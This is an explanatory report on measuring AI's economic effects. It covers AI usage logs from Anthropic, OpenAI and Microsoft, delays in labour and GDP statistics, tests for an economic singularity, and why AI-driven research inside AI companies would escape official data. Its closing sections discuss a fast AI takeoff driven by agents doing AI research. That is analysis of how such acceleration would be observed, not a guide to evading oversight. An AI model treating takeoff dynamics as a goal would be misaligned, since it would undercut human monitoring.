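All five measures are Claude's judgements of conversations with Claude. This matters most for success, because Claude is judging its own work. If the property manager thanks Claude and logs off, the conversation may be rated a success even if her letters misstate what a tenant owes. The success rate was lower in the API data, at 49 percent. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can correct mistakes as they go. Another possible reason is that a single step doesn't show whether the whole job succeeded.

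Anthropic checked the new measures against a researcher's ratings of a small set of chats that users sent in as feedback. For the API, it used internal and artificial data. It describes the measures as directionally accurate, meaning a higher score probably reflects a real difference, although the number itself may be wrong. Some outside evidence supports this. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with the times developers actually took in an earlier study.

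A model labels conversations more accurately for some questions than for others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared a model's labels for 194 conversations with labels given by people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement was 0.82 on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, and 0.55 on whether the user was asking for information, asking for something to be done or simply expressing a feeling. About a third of the model's "expressing" labels were correct.

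Anthropic has also used Claude's estimates to calculate how much AI could raise US productivity. Cutting a task from an hour to ten minutes counts as a sixfold speed-up, and Anthropic weights these gains by each task's share of wages. This method gave an estimate of 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade. When Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points with the chat data and 1.0 with the API data.

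The choice of tasks affects the result even more. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and chose that cut-off because it reproduced an earlier estimate. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points. The calculation is therefore better for comparing assumptions than for forecasting growth.

### Main results of the 2026 reports

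In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 46 percent of API records. Fixing software errors was the most common task in both. Office and administrative tasks had grown by three percentage points in three months, to 13 percent of API records, as businesses used Claude to sort emails, process invoices and manage calendars.

The automated share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 41 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in August, then fell to 45 percent in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But between August and November, the company also began using a newer Claude model to classify conversations. It says such switches tend to have modest effects, but a modest effect could explain much of a four-point fall.

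The March report, *Learning curves*, covers 5 to 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24 to 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent as more casual users signed up. The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

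Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 4 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks with the same models in the same countries. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it before six months had passed.

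Both reports estimate that about 49 percent of occupations have had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in Claude's traffic. This figure combines all the samples so far, so it cannot fall, even if people stop using Claude for some of the tasks. It also counts a task that appeared a few times the same as one that Claude does every day.

Trends estimated from short samples can be unstable. In January, Anthropic used three months of data to estimate that use per person would become equal across US states in two to five years. With three more months of data, it changed the estimate to five to nine years.

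#### Hourly samples and a survey of users

For the June report, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling, which gives hourly results. Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. People asked for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These patterns suggest the labels follow real events, at least for topics that are easy to recognise.

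The June report also classifies what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common result, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent. For the same kind of output, people leave more of the work to agents. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but a single human message in Claude Code, its coding agent.

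Anthropic also began a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to samples of the respondents' sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job, but respondents were more worried about junior colleagues. Those who handed over the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects.

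The respondents are not representative of workers in general. About 30 percent worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions. The survey is more useful for checking the logs. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's exposure measure indicates for their occupation, so the measure may understate how much work frequent users can already delegate to AI.

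### How old the figures are

The January report came out on 15 January 2026, eight weeks after its sample ended. It had no data on the use of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, because the sample ended four days before the model's release. Opus 4.5 had been on sale for more than seven weeks when the report came out. The March report included Opus 4.5 and came out just under six weeks after its sample ended.

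Hourly sampling has not made the published figures more current. Readers learned of the mid-April surge in tax questions in late June, about ten weeks later. On 16 November, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed its last update as 26 June, and its newest data were more than five months old. Anthropic's *Economics* page listed no later index report that month.

Anthropic has published narrower studies since June, including *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). A study of how researchers use Claude, released on 5 November, covered 207,049 sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions. These studies can't extend the index because they cover different users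 and questions.

### OpenAI's data

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers individual accounts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. They classified messages automatically by topic, by whether they related to work, and by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing. Asking for information was the most common, at about half of all messages. According to figures in National Review, writing made up 40 percent of work messages in June 2025, and about two thirds of writing requests were to edit or otherwise change the user's own text.

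The instructions for labeling messages as work or non-work can be very simple. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a model marks each message 1 if it is likely to be part of work and 0 if not. The example of a non-work message is "does ice reduce pimples?", although a pharmacist might ask that for a customer.

OpenAI checked its labels against people's judgements using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This check may overstate how well the labels work on private messages. The outside researchers who used Anthropic's tool also tested their questions on WildChat, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

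In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the research into a regular series named Signals. The series contains only aggregate figures, with a little random noise added so that nobody can work out an individual's data. It leaves out users under 18 and people who have opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages up to September, a lag of less than four weeks, which is close to that of the monthly jobs figures.

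OpenAI publishes separate figures for businesses in *Enterprise signals*. The August edition ranks business customers by the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce per active user. In June 2026, the models produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user for the top tenth as for firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, produced 64 percent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT for business customers.

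Usage logs can also conflict with surveys. In surveys, executives and managers report using AI more than other workers do, but OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) found that six months after adoption, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. Both could be true if a larger share of executives use AI but each of them uses it less. Executives may also overstate their use.

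### Microsoft's data

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Working with AI* (2025), analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They classified the activities users wanted help with separately from those the AI performed. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user wants to repair equipment and the AI gives advice. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

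This distinction matters for jobs. Anthropic's matching could treat the printer conversation as a repair task, although the AI repaired nothing. Tomlinson and colleagues can instead ask whether AI helps repairers or does the work of people who advise them. They score each occupation by combining how often its activities appear, how often the AI succeeds at them and how much of each activity it can do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this score in its exposure categories. Some of the evidence on success comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which don't depend on a model's judgement but cover only users who choose to give them.

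*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), another study based on Microsoft's data, compares countries by income. Anthropic's January report cites Microsoft's finding that people in poorer countries use AI more for school and people in richer countries use it more for leisure, and reports a similar pattern with Claude. Agreement between two companies' logs is better evidence than either alone, but their definitions differ in places. Under Microsoft's instructions, paid work includes PhD students' work and personal projects that could raise someone's earnings, so its share of use for work may not be comparable with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

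Microsoft also estimates the share of people in each country who use AI, based on activity on its own products, adjusted for its market share, internet access and population. It estimated that 28.3 percent of working-age people in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. This looks too low compared with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. If three quarters of working-age people have jobs, those users would make up about 31 percent of the working-age population, not counting anyone who uses AI only at home. Either Microsoft's adjustments miss some users or the survey overstates use.

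### What the shares can hide

A type of use can grow rapidly even as its share of the total falls. Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages fell from 47 to 27 percent of all messages on individual ChatGPT accounts between June 2024 and June 2025. Total messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion a day over the same period, so work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. The Anthropic Economic Index reports mostly shares, without the totals needed for the same calculation for Claude. Those shares would stay the same even if every use of Claude grew tenfold in a month.

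Work can also move from one product to another. OpenAI's data on individual users leave out Codex, so if a programmer moved all her coding to Codex and kept ChatGPT for recipes, the data would show her work use falling to zero. Counting users would miss most of this change. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that fewer than 1 percent of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5 percent of individual users' output tokens.

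Anthropic has seen coding move from Claude.ai to its API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in the API data. Claude Code splits a job into smaller requests, which Claude then labels as separate tasks. The automated share of API records fell sharply in February even though coding agents made up more of the traffic, possibly because an agent's steps look like back-and-forth discussion when Claude classifies them one at a time.

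Better models may not raise the measured success rate, because users choose which tasks to give them. In the January data, the API success rate was about 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more. If a new model led users to replace one-hour tasks with five-hour ones, the success rate might stay the same or fall while the model did far more work.

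Changes of definition can also break a series. In May 2026, OpenAI defined "frontier firms" as those at the 95th percentile of use and reported that they used 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms (*How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, 2026). By August, the term meant the top 10 percent, so the August figure of 8.3 should not be compared with the May figure. The August edition does include a comparable figure for January.

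Developers also have different customers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations, but only 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages were about programming. The categories don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Data from either company alone would be misleading about how much AI use is coding. Combining the two would require each company's total traffic in the same units, which their reports don't provide.

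Developers also decide what to leave out. OpenAI publishes countries' ranks by messages per person instead of the number of messages. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports growth for languages relative to July 2023 instead of the number of users. A developer may have good commercial reasons for withholding these numbers, but without them outsiders can't calculate how much total use is growing. Capelouto (2026) notes in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* that OpenAI also gave its August business figures to a news site first.

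Anthropic does not appear to publish only flattering results. It cut its productivity estimate by a third or more after accounting for failures, and it reported that the spread of Claude across US states had slowed. But outsiders cannot tell what the company has measured and not published.

### What no other source records

Despite these problems, the logs are the only regular source on the tasks people give to AI. The Census Bureau rarely asks firms what they use AI for, and payment records show that a firm bought AI but not why. In the March report, Anthropic found two changes that an adoption rate would not show. Automated sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, had at least doubled as a share of API traffic in three months, and so had automated trading and market monitoring.

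Researchers can also use the logs to measure how much work people hand over in a single request. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The estimates may be inaccurate, but an error of the same size in January and June would not explain the rise. The worker survey's question about time saved could not detect this change.

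Other researchers have used the data to study jobs. "Canaries" found that young workers fared worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. This finding depends on Anthropic's data on whether people use Claude to automate tasks or to augment their own work, which no government survey collects by occupation.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, including METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. One group, from Stanford University, found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings for being inconvenient.

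In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they could not check whether Claude had understood their questions. Anthropic's staff reword questions over several weeks to address this problem, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

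## How late the statistics would show a rapid acceleration

If AI began to change the economy quickly, people would learn of it late even if official statistics captured the changes, because every figure describes a period that has already ended and small early changes are hard to tell from noise.

| Source | Frequency | Publication lag | Smallest reliable change | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
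| Unemployment claims | Weekly | 5 days | No sampling error, but erratic from week to week | Small, a week later |
| Census AI adoption rate | Every two weeks | 18 days | About 1 point between rounds | None |
| Unemployment rate | Monthly | 3 weeks | 0.2 points in one month, 0.3 over three | Seasonal factors, once a year |
| Payroll jobs | Monthly | 3 weeks | 122,000 in one month, 187,000 over three | Two monthly revisions, then a yearly one averaging 0.2% of jobs |
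| GDP growth | Quarterly | 4 weeks | About 1 point, judging by revisions in 2026 | Two further estimates, then yearly and five-yearly updates |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Irregular | 6 to 10 weeks | Depends on labelling errors more than sampling | Breaks when the labelling model changes |
| Near-complete job count (QCEW) | Quarterly | 5 to 6 months | No sampling error | Minor corrections |
| Jobs by occupation (OEWS) | Annual | 11 months | Varies by occupation | Each edition mixes three years of replies |

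The thresholds for jobs and unemployment account only for sampling error, at the 90 percent confidence level. They also change over time. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) compares February 2022 and June 2025, when unemployment rates were similar. From the first month to the second, the response rate fell from 73.7 to 67.4 percent, and the smallest reliable monthly change in the unemployment rate rose from 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points.

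### The lag rule

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in L months. So if a newly published figure is L months old:

true level now = published level × 2^(L/d)

If the number of displaced workers doubles every three months, a statistic published nine months late understates it by a factor of 2^(9/3), or 8. A report of 100,000 displaced workers would come out when there were already 800,000. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators lag by about nine months, although Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, puts the lag at four to six months, which would make the factor between 2.5 and 4. Tax records are among the few sources on the income of independent contractors, but Beech estimates that they take one to two years to become usable for research. By then the true level would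 be 16 to 256 times the recorded one.

The Census Bureau's business survey is far more current. Its figures are 18 days old when released, so a quantity that doubled every three months would by then be only about 15 percent above its published level.

A long reference period makes the problem worse. If an agency publishes a calendar-year average ten months after the year ends, a quantity that doubles every three months will by then be about 10 times its December level and about 30 times the published average.

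Readers could correct for the lag if they knew the doubling time, but they would have to estimate it from the same late and noisy figures. Someone who thought the doubling time was four months when it was really three would multiply a nine-month-old figure by 4.8 instead of 8. This correction also works only while the doubling continues, and an adoption rate of 25 percent can double only twice before reaching 100 percent.

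### A worked illustration

In an invented example, workers displaced by AI equal 0.05 percent of employment in January, and their number doubles every three months. All of them count as unemployed and none finds another job. Everything else in the economy follows a known trend, so the example is close to a best case for detection.

According to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), 6.9 million people were unemployed in November 2026, or 4.0 percent of the labour force. That implies a labour force of about 172 million, of whom about 166 million were employed. The number of displaced workers is then 83,000 in January, 166,000 in April, 331,000 in July, 662,000 in October and 1.3 million the next January.

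The table shows when the displaced workers would first move each figure by more than its threshold. Claims have no official threshold, so the example uses an assumed one of 20,000 extra claims a week. The assumed threshold for the near-complete count is a shortfall of 0.2 percent of jobs.

| Source and test | First clear data | Published | Displaced by then, as a share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
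| Unemployment claims, 20,000 extra a week | End of July | Early August | 0.2% |
| Payroll jobs, change over three months | August | Early September | 0.3% |
| Payroll jobs, change over one month | October | Early November | 0.5% |
| Unemployment rate, change over three months | December | Early January | 0.75% |
| Near-complete job count | July to September | About March | 1.2% |
| Unemployment rate, change over one month | March | Early April | 1.5% |

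The payroll survey gives a clear result four months before the unemployment rate does, because its sample is much larger. The near-complete count comes out so late that it would only confirm what people already knew.

The headline payroll figure would look unremarkable for longer than the table suggests. J News Network reports that job growth averaged 67,000 a month over the year before November 2026. If that were the trend, payrolls in the example would keep growing through June and fall by about 1,000 in July. The first monthly fall larger than the margin of error would come in December and be published in January. The real figure for November 2026, a loss of 6,000 jobs, would be consistent with the example's July, but also with many other explanations.

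In practice, some displaced workers would find other jobs, retire or stop looking. If only half of them counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would show the change three months later than if all of them did, because a signal that doubles every three months needs three months to make up for being halved. Similarly, if only half of them applied for unemployment benefits, claims would not give a clear result until late October. Beech notes that in some years most unemployed people have not applied.

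### Faster and slower doubling

Statisticians can also detect slower changes in the payroll survey by comparing months that are further apart. Bureau of Labor Statistics slides put the threshold for detection at 260,000 jobs over six months and 340,000 over twelve. The next table uses whichever comparison gives a clear result first and shows the time left from then until displaced workers equal 5 percent of employment.

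| Doubling time | First clear payroll data | Published | Time left until 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | March | April | 4 months |
| 3 months | August | September | 12 months |
| 6 months | April of the second year | May | 2 years |
| 12 months | February of the fourth year | March | 3½ years |

The faster displacement grows, the easier it is to detect, but the less time there is to respond. Displacement that doubled every month would show up in the payroll figures within three months of January and reach 5 percent of employment just four months after that. Publishing the payroll figures two weeks sooner would usefully extend those four months by two weeks, but would hardly matter in the slowest case.

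### Why one reading would not settle it

A change larger than the threshold is probably real, but it could have many causes. The St. Louis Fed found four statistically significant three-month changes in the unemployment rate between January 2022 and January 2026. One was a fall during the recovery from the pandemic, and the other three were rises, in October 2023, in June and July 2024, and in September 2025. Each reflected a real change in the labour market, but none began a runaway increase. A recession, or a trade shock that closed factories, could produce the same first reading as AI.

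Seasonal adjustment can also mislead. Payroll employment in education falls by about 20 percent at the end of the spring term and recovers in the autumn, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS removes the usual swing, but if schools hired a little late one year, the adjusted figures could show a loss of jobs that soon reversed. And if firms made AI-related cuts at the same time each year, BLS's model would gradually start to remove some of them as seasonal.

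The more series people watch, the more false alarms they get. At the 90 percent confidence level, a series in which nothing has changed has a 5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant move in the worrying direction. With 20 independent series, the chance that at least one shows such a move in a given month is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent.

Raising the threshold from 1.6 to 2.8 standard errors would keep the chance of any false alarm among the 20 series at about 5 percent, with only a modest delay in detection. A quantity that doubles every three months would take about 2.3 months to grow from the lower threshold to the higher one. Waiting for a second or third reading would cause a similar delay. If the quantity doubled every month, the stricter threshold would delay detection by less than a month.

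Revisions are harder to allow for, because they can all go in the same direction. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the payroll survey had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs. That is more than the total number of workers displaced by November in the example. An error of that size could hide the first eleven months of displacement, and its correction could be mistaken for displacement.

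Even when economists accept the numbers, they may disagree about what they mean, as Rainey shows for the November 2026 jobs report.

### How long it takes to recognise a recession

Recessions give some idea of how long economists would take to agree that growth had accelerated. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each recession began and ended. It looks at employment, income, spending, sales and industrial production, and has no fixed formula.

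According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the bureau's dating committee has announced the start of each recession since 1980 between 4 and 12 months after the economy peaked, or about 7 months on average. It has taken 8 to 21 months to announce the start of a recovery. Something that doubled every three months would grow more than fivefold in 7 months and sixteenfold in 12.

The shortest delay was for the pandemic recession, when the economy collapsed within weeks. The payroll and household surveys for March 2020 covered the period around the 12th, before most of the losses. The committee normally gives unemployment claims little weight, but it relied on them then because they showed the collapse in the second half of the month. If AI caused employment to collapse suddenly, claims might again be the first good evidence.

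These delays partly reflect the committee's purpose. The committee waits until it has no doubt and the usual revisions are in, and it has not had to change a date since 1978. People who need a warning can accept more mistakes. The economist James Hamilton publishes a recession index with a delay of only one quarter to allow for GDP revisions. It stood at 3.5 percent in October 2026, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). But the committee's decisions and Hamilton's index are both based on data from many past recessions, and there is no comparable record for an AI takeoff.

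### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Without past cases, economists have to work out from theory what the data should look like. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, does this with a model in which output comes from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Growth in the model is:

output growth = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

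α is capital's share of income, and effective capital is capital adjusted for improvements in its quality. If labour is constant and effective capital grows by 10 percent a year, output grows by 4 percent when α is 0.4 and by 8 percent when it is 0.8.

How α changes depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper capital by using so much more of it that α rises towards 1. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, which the economy can produce more of, and growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop increasing output.

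Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point when growth passes 20 percent a year, close to the 19 percent at which output doubles in four years. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. Nordhaus then applies six tests to American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Data it needs | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
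| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Estimates of how firms respond to the relative cost of capital and labour | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Output, hours worked and capital | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | National income, split into pay and everything else | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Capital stocks adjusted for quality | Negative |
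| Rising share of information capital | Capital stocks by type of asset | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Productivity by industry | Negative |

The dates come from extending past trends. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80 percent around 2100. Extending trends is a weak way to forecast an acceleration, because the trend would look slow until the acceleration began. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* adds that growth in the model speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes. A takeoff in which AI speeds up AI research would therefore follow a different path, probably a much faster one.

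The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests, keeping those on productivity, capital's share and information capital. It drops the tests on the elasticity and hidden productivity because nobody regularly estimates them. It also drops the test on capital relative to output because a takeoff could push that ratio either way. It adds measures such as electricity generation and interest rates. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon.

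On 1 July 2026, the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. The strong ratings were for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets. The lab rated growth in output and productivity as neutral.

The ratings compare each indicator's average over the past year with a range of outcomes simulated from data up to 2019. An indicator in the top fifth of the range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence. Six of the 12 indicators rate at least mild, while two or three would be expected to by chance. The difference is less striking than it seems because several indicators move together.

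The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also centres each range on the indicator's 2010 level, so a trend that continued from before 2019 can count as evidence. The lab describes both indicators with strong ratings as continuing a historical rise, so those ratings are poor evidence of anything that began with generative AI. The rating for interest rates is fragile too, because the lab rated them neutral in an earlier version with the same description of the data.

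Monthly updates don't make the underlying data newer. The main government account of productivity by industry, for example, still ends in 2024. Averaging over a year adds more delay, since the one-year average of something that doubles every three months is about a third of its latest level.

### What short-term GDP forecasts can add

Some forecasting models estimate GDP growth before BEA publishes it, a practice called nowcasting. The best known is GDPNow, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. It divides GDP into 13 components and predicts each from monthly data such as retail sales, housing starts and trade, using past statistical relationships. It also forecasts any monthly data that are not out yet. The bank updates the estimate six or seven times a month.

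For the third quarter of 2026, GDPNow's first estimate was due on 30 July and BEA's on 29 October. This three-month lead is valuable because it covers a full doubling in the example above. But the early estimates rely mostly on forecasts of months that have barely begun.

The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) reports that even its last estimate of GDP growth before BEA's release has missed by 0.77 percentage points on average since 2011. That error is about as large as the net contribution of AI-related investment to growth in the first quarter of 2026.

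The model's errors can be larger when the economy does something unusual. The Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) describes how a surge in gold imports distorted the model's estimate for early 2025. The standard model's final estimate showed GDP shrinking at a 2.7 percent rate, while a version that excluded gold showed it shrinking at 1.5 percent. Both estimates of growth were too low, partly because they assumed that inventories would add 0.3 points, compared with 2.25 points in BEA's first estimate. A rush to import AI servers could cause similar errors if the servers appeared in the trade data before they appeared in the data on investment or inventories.

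BEA's first figure is itself uncertain. On 25 June 2026, GDPNow put second-quarter growth at 2.5 percent. BEA first reported 1.5 percent and later revised that to 2.2 percent, which reduced the forecast's apparent error from 1.0 percentage point to 0.3.

A nowcast could therefore give early notice of a jump in growth of several percentage points, but not of the smaller changes that would probably come first. GDPNow also misses anything BEA leaves out, because it copies BEA's methods to predict BEA's figure.

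## What a fast takeoff could do without appearing in the statistics

A fast takeoff could bring changes that no survey, tax record or payment file captures, even after a delay. The most important is AI companies' use of their own systems for AI research, because the feedback loop behind a takeoff would start there.

### AI research inside AI companies

OpenAI's researchers delegate much of their work to AI agents. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46 percent without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November and summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says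 agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex jobs writing the code that runs finished models. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

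Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude led. That share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

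Anthropic also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

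Official statistics don't measure how much of an AI developer's research is done by agents. The developer would answer yes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use whether agents did 1 percent of its research or 90 percent. Ramp's payment data would miss this work because the developer doesn't buy its own models, and developers' regular usage reports cover customers' use. In the household survey, each respondent represents about 3,500 people, so a developer with 5,000 staff would have one or two of them in the sample. Doubling its staff would change employment by less than a twentieth of the payroll survey's monthly margin of error.

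Estimates of computing power could also miss a fast takeoff. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing five leading developers use, but its totals combine research, training and serving customers. A developer can change what its computers do without changing the total. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's September report on research acceleration, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the fall.

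### How the accounts would record the work

GDP would include some of the research that AI agents do inside companies, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis values research that a company does for itself at cost. Suppose a researcher who costs a company $3,000 a day starts using agents whose daily work would sell for $2,400 and takes $800 of computing. Nobody buys the agents' work, so it adds nothing to consumption or exports. If the company rents extra computers for the agents, its recorded investment in research and development rises from $3,000 to $3,800 a day. If it uses computers it was already renting for training, recorded investment stays at $3,000.

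Suppose a company's new model does twice as much research as its old one on the same computers. The company's costs stay the same, so recorded investment doesn't change, even though this kind of improvement would drive a takeoff.

The sums are also tiny compared with GDP. If a developer had 2,000 researchers who each used $2,400 of AI a day, 250 days a year, the total at list prices would be $1.2 billion, or 0.004 percent of a $30 trillion economy. The actual cost would probably be lower.

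GDP could fall as research accelerated. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so developers may have to choose between serving customers and doing research. Suppose a developer rents computers for $10 million and sells $15 million of household subscriptions that run on them. If it uses those computers to run its own research agents instead, consumption falls by $15 million and research investment rises by about $10 million, so GDP falls by about $5 million. Anyone following the company's sales would think demand for AI was weakening.

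### More use by the same firms

The same problem affects ordinary firms that already use AI. A firm that answers yes to the Census question can multiply its use many times without changing its answer. OpenAI is an extreme case, and the table compares its researchers' use with the national adoption rate. The March spending figure is from the investor Tunguz.

| | Late March 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
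|---|---|---|---|
| AI used by the median OpenAI researcher per day, at list prices | $14 | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agents' running time per researcher, in 8-hour workdays per day | under 1 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| US employers that use AI | 18.9% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

The value of the median OpenAI researcher's AI use grew about 170-fold in roughly seven months, while the national adoption rate grew by less than a third. OpenAI is unlike most firms, and its researchers pay nothing for the AI they use. But the Census survey would record OpenAI the same way in all three columns.

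Total capacity also grew much faster than adoption. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* combines chip sales with data on how well the chips run AI models. It estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Census adoption rate rose about 1.4-fold between November 2025 and early October 2026. If firms' use had grown in line with agent capacity, the average firm using AI would have used about 3.3 times as much as before.

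The comparison is rough because the periods differ, the capacity estimate is not limited to American firms, and capacity is not the same as use. But if demand is growing faster than supply, idle chips probably explain little of the difference.

Asking about hours would help only up to a point. Someone who works eight hours can report at most eight hours of AI use, but 5.7 agent workdays are about 46 hours of running time. The Census Bureau has also published some data on how much faster workers complete tasks with AI, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, but the bureau's fortnightly series still relies on a yes-or-no question.

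Firms' spending would be a better measure of intensity, but the official data are old. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey covers about 350,000 companies. Newsroom America carried the Bureau's announcement of the survey's 2024 results on 24 November 2026, almost 23 months after that year ended.

### A few very large users

AI use could grow enormously at a few hundred companies and hardly at all elsewhere. Ramp's data show that 1 percent of businesses already account for 80 percent of its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If those businesses used ten times as much AI and everyone else's use stayed the same, total use would be 8.2 times as high (0.8 × 10 + 0.2), but neither the adoption rate nor the median firm's use would change.

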